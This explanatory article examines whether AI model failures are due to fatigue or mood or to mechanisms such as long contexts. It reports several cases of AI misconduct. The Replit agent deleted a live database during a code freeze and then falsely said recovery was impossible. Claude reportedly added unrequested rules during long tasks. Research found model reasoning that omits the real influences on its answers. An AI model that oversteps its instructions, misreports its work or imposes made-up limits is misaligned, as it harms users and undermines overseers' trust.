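# Fatigue and Mood as Explanations of AI Failure

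## What would it mean for an AI model to be tired?

People often explain the failures of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in human terms. If a model's answers become short and careless after three hours of work on one document, the user might conclude that the model is tired. Other users call a model lazy, bored, anxious or sulky. In a *fatigue explanation*, a person attributes a failure to tiredness or overwork and uses that explanation to predict what the model will do or to choose a fix. A *mood explanation* is used the same way, but the supposed cause is a passing emotional state such as boredom or panic. The alternative is a *mechanistic explanation*, which refers only to the parts and settings that produce the output.

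The choice of explanation matters most to overseers, anyone responsible for checking or correcting an AI system's work, because each explanation suggests a different response. A tired colleague needs a break, but whether a language model could need one depends on how it produces text and on what, if anything, builds up or runs down while it works.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into *tokens* (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them.

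To write a reply, software feeds the model all the text so far and gets back a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one token, partly at random. This step is *sampling*, and the temperature setting controls how random it is. The software adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. A reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 runs of the model, all with the same weights.

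A model's *context* is the text it receives at each round, and its *context window* is the maximum length of that text. Users see only part of the context, which usually starts with a *system prompt*, hidden instructions from the company that operates the service. Software called the *harness* assembles the context, runs tools such as a web search or a code editor, and adds their results.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the service as stateless, which means the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, part of the manual for the coding harness Claude Code, likewise says that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", so the harness re-sends the system prompt, the project's notes, every earlier message and every tool result.

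Anthropic notes that a developer can write the earlier replies in a conversation by hand, so they need not come from Claude. A model that has "worked" all day is therefore in the same condition as one that has just received a forged record with identical text, and any tiredness would have to be in that text.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

The conversation itself carries over because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, but it doesn't always stay complete. When a Claude Code session grows long, the harness can replace the message history with a summary, which is called compaction. It also drops the oldest images once their number or total size would exceed a limit, and Anthropic warns that Claude can no longer see them after that. A user who refers back to an early screenshot may mistake Claude's inability to see it for a lapse of attention.

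Saved notes carry over too. Claude Code loads a file of project instructions at the start of each session, so a bad note written on Monday can spoil Tuesday's work in a conversation that is otherwise new. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that the developer sends only the new message. That changes where the text sits and nothing else.)

Processing a long text produces many intermediate results, which the provider stores for a while because recomputing them at every turn would be slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for developers gives this cache a lifetime of five minutes or an hour, which restarts with each use. The cache is the best candidate for a hidden bodily state, since it is the only item here that stays in the machine and expires with time. But by Anthropic's account, it affects speed and price and not the response,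 which is identical with or without it.

Nothing else persists, neither a reserve of energy nor a running total of hours worked. The closest equivalent is a line of text. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive a short notice after each tool call with the number of tokens used and the number left, for instance 35,000 used out of 200,000. This notice may well change how a model behaves late in a session, but only in the way any other sentence in the context might, and a false number would presumably have the same effect as a true one.

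### Tiredness in people

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British air crews were missing German submarines on their radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). He built a laboratory version of the job, in which a pointer moves round a clock face in regular steps and the watcher has to report its rare double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that people reliably get worse at this after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and people who spend hours checking AI output are not exempt from it.

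Mackworth also found that a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did a telephone call or telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. Alertness also follows a daily rhythm, and losing a night's sleep measurably affects performance even on a three-minute reaction test.

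The evidence on motivation is mixed. *Fatigue in multiple sclerosis* (2024) points to a growing literature in which rewards such as money reverse the effects of long work on a task, in healthy people as well as patients. But *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022) notes that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive without mistakes in clock tests of more than two hours. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found that the benefit of feedback depends on the watcher's cognitive ability.

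Researchers have not settled why any of this happens. *Mental Fatigue and Sports Performance of Athletes* (2024) lists four theories: the brain decides that the effort is no longer worth the reward, the task offers too little stimulation, some resource runs out, or waste products build up. Researchers also disagree about what declines. Watchers might lose the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, grow more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for stretches at a time. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover all the cases. Time on task is also not a safe measure of fatigue. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* (2026), fatigue rose with the effort people exerted but did not rise during rest periods of the same length.

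The theory closest to everyday talk of running out of energy has faced the most serious challenges. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in the 1990s that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, an effect they called ego depletion. According to *Cognitive Reserve?* (2024), a first large analysis of 198 comparisons found a solid, medium-sized effect, but it disappeared when other researchers corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results. A replication in 23 laboratories then failed to find the effect. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's tiring task kept only one of the three features of the original.

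Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested the effect again with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The groups differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis that included the excluded participants found a significant difference of 0.08, and the effect looked larger in people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the test doesn't settle whether the effect exists, and *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) cites other preregistered experiments that found small but significant effects.

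So "tired" describes a pattern and implies expectations about what makes it better or worse, but it doesn't identify an agreed mechanism that one could look for in a computer.

### Three ways to mean it

Someone who says that a model is tired may be using a figure of speech, like saying that an old car is struggling up a hill. They may also mean that the model's answers have been getting worse during the session, which anyone can check against the transcript, without saying why. Or they may be making a causal claim that work has worn something down in the model, making its answers worse, and that rest would restore their quality.

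The claim that tiredness caused a model's decline implies a fix, which can be wrong, whereas a description of the decline implies none. In practice, people move from describing to explaining without noticing because they use the same sentence for both. A user who has correctly observed a decline then closes the laptop and tries again after lunch, as if the model needed rest.

### What the causal claim predicts

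If a model tired, its failures should increase with the amount of work it had done. Something like this happens in long conversations. The context grows with each turn, and Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as it grows, an effect called context rot. But a context can be long before the model has done any work, as when a user opens a conversation by pasting in a 300-page contract. The same weights may also serve a vast number of short conversations in a day, and if that work tired the model, the last users would get the worst answers. The weights can't cause such a decline, because serving conversations doesn't change them.

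Waiting cannot help the model itself, as it should if the model were tired, because a request sent after eight hours contains the same text as one sent after eight seconds and goes through the same weights. The only direct effect of a break is that the first reply afterward takes longer once the cached computation has expired.

A break can also change what the harness sends to the model. Claude Code can compact a long conversation that its user has left idle, so a person who comes back from lunch may be talking to a model with a much shorter context. Claude Code also installs its own updates at the next launch, so a new conversation the next morning may start from a different system prompt. Either change could make the answers better or worse, and either would look the same as the effect of a rest. A second attempt also samples new random tokens, which can improve an answer even without a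 wait. To separate these effects, a tester can wait and re-send the identical context, then shorten the context without waiting.

A third expectation is that *the decline should spread to unrelated tasks*. The evidence for this in humans, where the idea is called ego depletion, is weak, although most people believe that someone worn out by tax forms will also drive home badly. In a model, whether the decline spreads depends on where the new task begins. If the user changes the subject within the same conversation, the old text is still in the context and can continue to hurt performance. A new conversation removes that text, so only saved notes could carry the problem over.

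Claude Code can hand a job to a subagent, a second instance of a model that starts with its own instructions and none of the parent's history, or to a fork, which inherits the full history. If the model is worn out, both should do badly, but if the accumulated text is causing the trouble, only the fork should.

Finally, *motivation should restore performance*. Users can't pay a model, but they can encourage it with a message such as "take a deep breath, you can do this", and sometimes the next answer is better. The encouragement enters the context as text and shifts the probabilities of every token after it, as a plain restatement of the task would. An improvement therefore doesn't show that the model had unused capacity, at least until someone compares the encouragement with a neutral message of the same length. Many models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much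 a model works through a problem in text before it answers. This is the nearest thing to making a model try harder, and it is equally available at the first message and the two-hundredth. Mood explanations have more support on this point than fatigue explanations do, since researchers have found emotion representations inside models that change what the models do.

### A defence of human terms, and an old warning

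None of this makes human vocabulary illegitimate in general. Its best-known defence comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock whose insides they have never seen. In the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and it works on a chess computer, which will not take your knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so.

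Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He considers talk of beliefs and wants useful when it predicts something that we could not easily predict without it. Saying that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there fails this test, because everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put. Such talk often passes the test with chatbots. A user who thinks "it believes I want a summary" can usually guess what the chatbot will do next and how to correct it, which they could not do by thinking about its weights. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay, calls the stance practically indispensable for judging language models by their behaviour.

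Tiredness fits this defence badly. Dennett himself lists fatigue, along with malfunction and imperfect design, among the things that put a system's behaviour beyond what the intentional strategy can describe. The strategy assumes a rational agent, and a tired person no longer behaves quite like one. We predict what tired people do from what we know about how humans are built, for example that their attention flags after half an hour at a radar screen and recovers after a break. That is much closer to the design stance, and a language model has a different design. So a person can consistently hold that a chatbot "wants" to please its user and deny that it gets tired. The lectern test also applies. If "it's tired" predicts only what "the context is long" already predicted, it adds nothing. Where the predictions differ, such as on whether a lunch break would help, somebody can test them.

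The classic objection to such words is five years older. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized fellow AI researchers for several bad habits, including the "wishful mnemonic". Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* defines the term as giving part of a program an intuitive name, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, without evidence that the name applies. The name doesn't change what the program does, but people who read it come to credit the program with whatever usually goes with understanding or having a goal.

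McDermott was writing about programmers and the labels in their own code, whereas the user who calls a chatbot tired did not build it. But developers still supply a lot of the vocabulary. Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory" and compares a model that cannot track its remaining tokens to a cooking show contestant without a clock. These comparisons are useful, but a reader who has absorbed them may be more inclined to expect the model to tire late in a task. One remedy is to replace "tired" with a neutral label such as "state X", and then ask what evidence there is that state X builds up with work and goes away with rest.

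## Who explains AI failures by tiredness or mood?

Fatigue and mood explanations come from users, journalists, the companies that operate AI services, and sometimes the models' own replies. These groups overlap. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) writes as both a technology reporter and an annoyed customer. Claude refused to help with a short story Grush was planning, in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims, even after Grush repeatedly explained that it was fiction. Grush wondered whether the chatbot had become "sick of my pointless questions" and whether an AI can have a mental breakdown ("Probably not, but it sure feels like it").

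Grush then entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, which worked through the story without objecting. A new conversation would have helped if Claude had lost patience with Grush, but random sampling could also explain the different result, and one refusal and one success aren't enough to tell which it was. Grush's serious explanation was that Anthropic had probably tightened its safety rules to satisfy the government, which had called another of its models a security risk. The mood was a figure of speech for this mechanistic explanation. Many other people who talk about an AI's mood may also be speaking figuratively, so it is hard for an outsider to count those who mean it literally.

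Companies also use human terms. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. One of them, the founder of a dating service, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. Neither term strictly describes a mood, since sabotage implies a plan and overcaution a temperament. Arbus's phrase can also be read mechanistically, to mean that an agent writes a rule into its context early on and its later output follows that rule. His advice to ask Claude to review and remove such rules makes sense on that reading.

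The developers had some reason for suspicion. In June 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that deliberately limited its effectiveness on certain tasks without telling the user, and then apologized for it. A user who suspected that bad answers were deliberate could therefore have been right in June, although the intent was Anthropic's. Anthropic says the bad answers in November were not deliberate.

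### How common the vocabulary is

No one seems to have published a count of fatigue or mood terms used for AI, though researchers have counted human terms in general and asked people what they think AI is like.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason. They collected answers in 12 separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 metaphors after removing those that resembled ChatGPT's answers. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until 20 remained. The most common were tools and brains (about 10% each), followed by search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Children, teachers, friends and pets ranked lower.

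None of the 20 groups is a comparison to a tired worker or a moody colleague. Some respondents said the opposite, for example that AI is like a brain that "operates without emotions". The closest metaphor for failure is an uncle who is right half the time, and whose problem is that he talks a lot without understanding the context. But this is limited evidence about how people explain failures, because the researchers asked how AI works, not why it goes wrong. Someone who calls AI a calculator in a survey may still call it lazy when it fails.

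Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor makes AI sound. They used a language model to compare the probability of human pronouns in the sentence with the probability of "it":

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The share of metaphors scoring above zero rose by 34% over the period. Warmth, which the researchers measured by closeness to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. More people now seem to picture AI in a way that would make it easy to think of it as tired, though the survey doesn't show that they do.

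*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful count for journalism. Annotators read 49 articles about AI from the BBC, the *New York Times* and the technology site *The Register*, all published in May and June 2023, and sorted each claim into one of three classes. "We trained the model" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt" is ambiguous, because an expert reads it as a technical term and a lay reader may not. "The model understands" is explicitly anthropomorphic.

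Of the 49 articles, 43 (88%) contained at least one ambiguous or explicit case, but only 55 of the 756 claims in them (7.3%) were explicit, and about three quarters were not anthropomorphic. In summaries of research papers from a large 2022 conference on language technology, 2.9% of claims were explicit. So reporters used plainly human terms more often than researchers did, but still in a small minority of sentences. The explicit class includes both phrases like "the model knows" and any phrases like "the model panicked". Because knowing, saying and writing are such common verbs, moods are probably a small part of that 7.3%. The articles also date from 2023, before most people had spent a working day with an AI agent.

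### When Claude told people to go to bed

In the spring of 2026, Claude's replies began to treat the user as the tired one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit. Claude told one of them, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that the advice often came at about 8:30 in the morning, along with a suggestion to continue "in the morning". PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) traces the behavior back to at least March, in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. It also quotes a reply in which Claude tried to end a late coding session because "your work will be better after some sleep". This reply explains worse work by fatigue, which is sensible when the worker is human.

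Some users found the messages thoughtful and others irritating. Two popular theories among users were that Anthropic had built the behaviour in to look after them, or to save computing power by shortening their sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both unlikely, because Claude gets no information about a person's usage and because Anthropic had just signed a deal for a large amount of new computing capacity.

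Neither objection is very strong. A context with 200 messages about one bug is a fair sign of a long session, even without usage statistics. A company with more computers still pays to run them. A better reason for doubt is a post on X by Sam McAllister, a member of Anthropic's staff. McAllister called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and said that Anthropic was aware of it and hoped to fix it in future models, which companies don't usually say about a feature they planned.

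Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford who also runs a robotics software company, suggested that the phrases came from the training data. Liphardt said the model has "read 25,000 books" on the human need for sleep. This would explain why the phrases appeared at the wrong hours, since a phrase that people mostly write late at night can turn up in any conversation that resembles a late-night one. It doesn't explain why the complaints began when they did, because earlier models had presumably learned from much the same books.

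A change in the later stages of training would fit the timing better and has a precedent. According to PCWorld, ChatGPT once mentioned goblins obsessively. OpenAI traced this to instructions for a since-retired "nerdy" personality, which had carried over into the training of later models. McAllister's plan to wait for future models also points to training, since Anthropic could change a system prompt instruction in a day.

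Leo Derikiants, who heads a small AI research lab, proposed that the bedtime advice came from a hidden instruction in the system prompt. Outsiders can partly check this, because Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat service. The version of 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), includes an instruction to show "care for the person's mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation". That could plausibly lead a model to give bedtime advice, but neither this version nor the version of 9 November mentions sleep.

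The check is incomplete. The April prompt refers to a reminder that Anthropic adds to the user's message in long conversations, but doesn't give its text. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the descriptions of Claude's tools. A more serious problem for the theory is that the published prompt covers Claude's website and phone apps, while *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, a post for developers, offers a remedy for people who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface, where they write the system prompt themselves. If those people really got the same messages, Anthropic's wellbeing instruction can't be the whole cause.

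Derikiants offered a second theory, that a nearly full context window pushes the model toward phrases that wrap up a conversation, such as "good night". This theory is the most testable. If it is right, the messages should cluster in long conversations at any time of day, which would explain why Claude told some people to go to bed in the morning. Anyone with a few thousand transcripts could check this by plotting the messages against conversation length and time of day. Nobody seems to have published such a plot, and Derikiants said that a definite answer would need more research by Anthropic.

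The cause remained unresolved, and the workaround gave mixed results. PCWorld suggests a standing instruction not to comment on sleep, energy or the time of day, and reports that it worked for some users and failed for others, whereas the developer post calls a similar line reliable. The wrong hours are also puzzling, because Anthropic's published prompt has a slot for the current date and time. Perhaps the slot holds only the date, or becomes outdated as a conversation continues. McAllister's "character tic" is also a human term, but a fairly harmless one, because it describes a habit without implying a cause or suggesting rest as a remedy.

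### The agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, an AI agent attributed its own failure to a mood. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build apps by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. On 18 July, the agent deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*.

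When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it answered, according to Fortune, that it had run commands without authorization, panicked in response to empty queries (presumably database searches that returned nothing) and violated an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," it wrote. "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

The agent also wrote that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. By SaaStr's account, it claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". But Lemkin found the next day that the rollback function did work, and he recovered all the records. SaaStr gives a convincing reason for the mistake, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent made a confident claim without the information to support it, and this nearly kept Lemkin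 from recovering the data.

Reporters treated the agent's account as a confession. Fortune's headline quoted the apology, and its article said the agent "admitted" to panicking, a verb people normally reserve for facts. Particle.news put the company's response in its headline, but wrote below it that the agent had "attempted to cover up the mistake", which requires a motive as well as an error. Both articles described the agent in human terms mostly below the headline. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* led with the engineering.

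Replit put its effort into engineering. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never have been possible. According to Replit's announcement of the fix, excerpted by the aggregator PulseAugur, its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. An agent trying things out was therefore working on the real records. Replit separated development data from live data. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database and the published app to the production database, so the same destructive command would hit test data. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr had complained that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a code freeze, which left the freeze as a request in the agent's context.

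"It panicked" is supposed to explain why the agent issued the command, and "there was only one database" why the command could reach live data. Replit's fix works equally well whether or not the agent panicked, so it doesn't refute the panic explanation. But Replit could inspect the database arrangement and change it within days, without first settling what had happened inside the model.

### How far a model can explain itself

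Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. The same caution applies to "I panicked". The model receives the transcript with the user's question at the end and generates a likely continuation, as it does for any reply. Human writing is full of apologies in which someone who made a terrible mistake says that they panicked, so such a confession is likely whether or not anything resembling panic occurred. One of the developers in the November quarrel complained that Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it, which is roughly what one should expect if an accusation makes an admission likely.

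A simple test would be to give the same transcript to a different model, tell it that it was the agent, and ask it the same question. If that model writes the same confession, an outsider could have made up everything in the original.

Still, a model explaining its own transcript can use information that an outside reader lacks. When the same weights process the same text, they produce the same intermediate results as before, and the new answer can draw on these as well as on the words. Self-knowledge is therefore possible in principle, and researchers have tried to find out how much of it models have.

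Many results are discouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

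In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with its computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one, as schools teach it. That explanation describes well how people add, and the model most likely learned it from them.

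Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested directly for privileged access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

There is also evidence that models have some real access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. In a second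 experiment, closer to Lemkin's situation, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the processing before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it.

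The model in that experiment drew on its earlier internal state as well as the transcript, so it is too strong to say that models have no information about themselves beyond what they can read. But the access was narrow and failed most of the time, and nothing in a sentence showed whether the model had used it. The experiment also tested only a single planted concept, which is much simpler than the causes of a decision in the middle of a long task.

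To find out whether Replit's agent was in anything like a state of panic, someone would have to examine the model's internal activity when it issued the command, and nobody seems to have published such an examination. The transcript does show which commands the agent ran and in what order, and these were recorded before anyone asked the agent to explain itself.

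## Why do answers get worse as the text in front of the model grows?

The most common mechanistic alternative to "it got tired" is that the context has grown long. By the end of a long session, the model processes far more text for each new token than it did at the start, and much of that text is irrelevant to the latest question. Answers often get worse under these conditions, though how much worse depends on the model, the task and what the extra text contains.

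Replies can also get slower, which adds to the resemblance to tiredness. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, ran several open models on a small local machine and found that some took about twice as long to produce each token when the context was long. The models slow down because they have to compare each new token with more earlier ones, not because they are tired.

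### How attention spreads over a longer text

This comparison is called attention. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier token a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose one token in a contract answers the user's question, and its score is 8 points higher than the scores of all the other tokens, which are equal. With $n$ other tokens, its weight is $e^8/(e^8+n)$, where $e^8$ is about 2,981. That gives it 75% of the weight among 1,000 others, 23% among 10,000 and only 3% among 100,000. This effect is called attention dilution: the token's score stays the same, but its weight falls as the irrelevant tokens together take a larger share.

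Real models learn to counter this effect. To keep 75% of the weight among 100,000 others, the relevant token needs a lead of about 12.6 points, and making the text a hundred times longer raises that by only 4.6 points. A real model also computes attention many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so one part can find what another misses. Some designs limit how many tokens compete in certain layers. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, interleaves layers that attend to only a stretch of 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to the whole text.

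Models are now very good at finding a single fact in a long text. In the usual test, called needle in a haystack, a sentence is hidden in a long unrelated text and the model has to answer a question about it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models and found that the leading commercial ones made few errors on this kind of task even with 512,000 tokens of input, somewhat less than the length of *The Lord of the Rings*. The remaining problems are mostly with tasks that require more than finding something.

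### Does length do harm by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find everything it needs in a long text does as well as it does on a short one. They took short problems in math, general knowledge and coding, plus a very simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into the information and the question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

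With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. On the addition task, its accuracy had fallen by more than half at 7,000 tokens.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller but did not go away. The researchers then blocked two open models from attending to the filler, giving every filler token a weight of zero. This ruled out dilution and left only the greater distance between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy on the addition task still fell from 97% to 47%, so dilution can't be the whole cause. To explain the drop, Du and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training prepares models better for some distances between tokens than for others.

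The larger commercial models held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task with any amount of blank filler, and Gemini did better on school math problems with the filler than without it. A Claude Sonnet model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, a drop so far out of line with its other results that refusals or a formatting problem may have caused it.

A more recent pilot experiment also suggests that the effect isn't universal. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) used the same kind of padding on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and found that the rate of arithmetic failures stayed flat to within four points up to 63,000 tokens. Length alone clearly hurts some models on some tasks, but it may not hurt every model.

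### What the extra text contains

Real conversations contain text rather than blank padding. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how different kinds of surrounding text affect 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in short contexts, but it published its code for others to check.

In one experiment, Chroma hid a sentence about the best writing tip the narrator got from a college classmate, and asked the models what the tip was. It tested eight input lengths and put the sentence in 11 different positions. Accuracy fell faster as the text grew when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question, even though the better models could answer the same questions when the text was short.

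Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as one about a tip from a college *professor*. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. A long working session contains many similar distractors, because successive drafts of a paragraph resemble each other. A model that quotes the wrong draft late in the day may look inattentive, but it has more drafts to confuse than it had in the morning.

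The models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order. This is hard to reconcile with fatigue, since a tired person would presumably find scrambled essays harder to read. Chroma does not explain the result, or why answers generally get worse as the text grows.

Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested whether models could find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long. A harder version added eight near misses, each with a single pair of words swapped. The accuracy of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 generally dropped sharply as the task became harder in ways like this, even though the lists were no longer.

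### The beginning, the middle and the end

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that language models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. This is one of the best-known findings about long contexts, but it's now only partly true. Chroma found no notable difference between the 11 positions it tried in the hidden-sentence test. But when it asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, they placed the different word most accurately when it came early.

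The pattern persists in some newer models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, together with Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of outputs. The models had to answer questions using a supporting sentence in a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. All three were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle.

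Fatigue would produce a different pattern. Someone who tires while reading a 300-page report should absorb the least from the last chapters, but the models did relatively well with material at the end.

### Advertised length and usable length

The size of a model's context window is a poor predictor of how well the model will use a text that long. Willison (2025) quoted the developer of the coding tool Aider, who wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Some models at the time accepted more than 100,000 tokens.

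*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered context windows of a million tokens, but that their models differed widely in how reliably they used them. The comparison uses an eight-needle test, in which the model has to reproduce the reply to one of several very similar requests in a long conversation. The scores below come from that article, a comparison by CodingFleet and, for GPT-6 Astra, Willison.

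| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512K–1M tokens | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512K–1M tokens | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512K–1M tokens | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M tokens | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K–1M tokens | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so on this test the gap between advertised and usable length has almost closed. But progress wasn't steady. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than the model it replaced, and a user who switched to it could have found that it seemed to tire sooner on the same work.

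Tasks that depend on the whole text are still difficult. *LEAPS* includes a version of the cup game, with 100 tables, five cups and three balls on each, and a long list of swaps. The model has to say where the balls on one table end up. Yen and colleagues call this state tracking, and a coding agent does something similar when it keeps track of a file's contents through many edits.

As the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on state tracking fell from 2.07 to 1.28, Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.04 to 0.82, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 2.04 to 0.52. These scores are in standard deviations from the average over all models and lengths. At 512,000 tokens, leading models often did no better than a simple guess on the cup game and two similar tasks.

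A longer cup game has more swaps, though, so these results mix the effects of length and difficulty. The models also had to solve it without code, which a working agent could use. In a graph-search test that Agentpedia cites from Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, but the graph grows along with the text, so length and difficulty are mixed there too.

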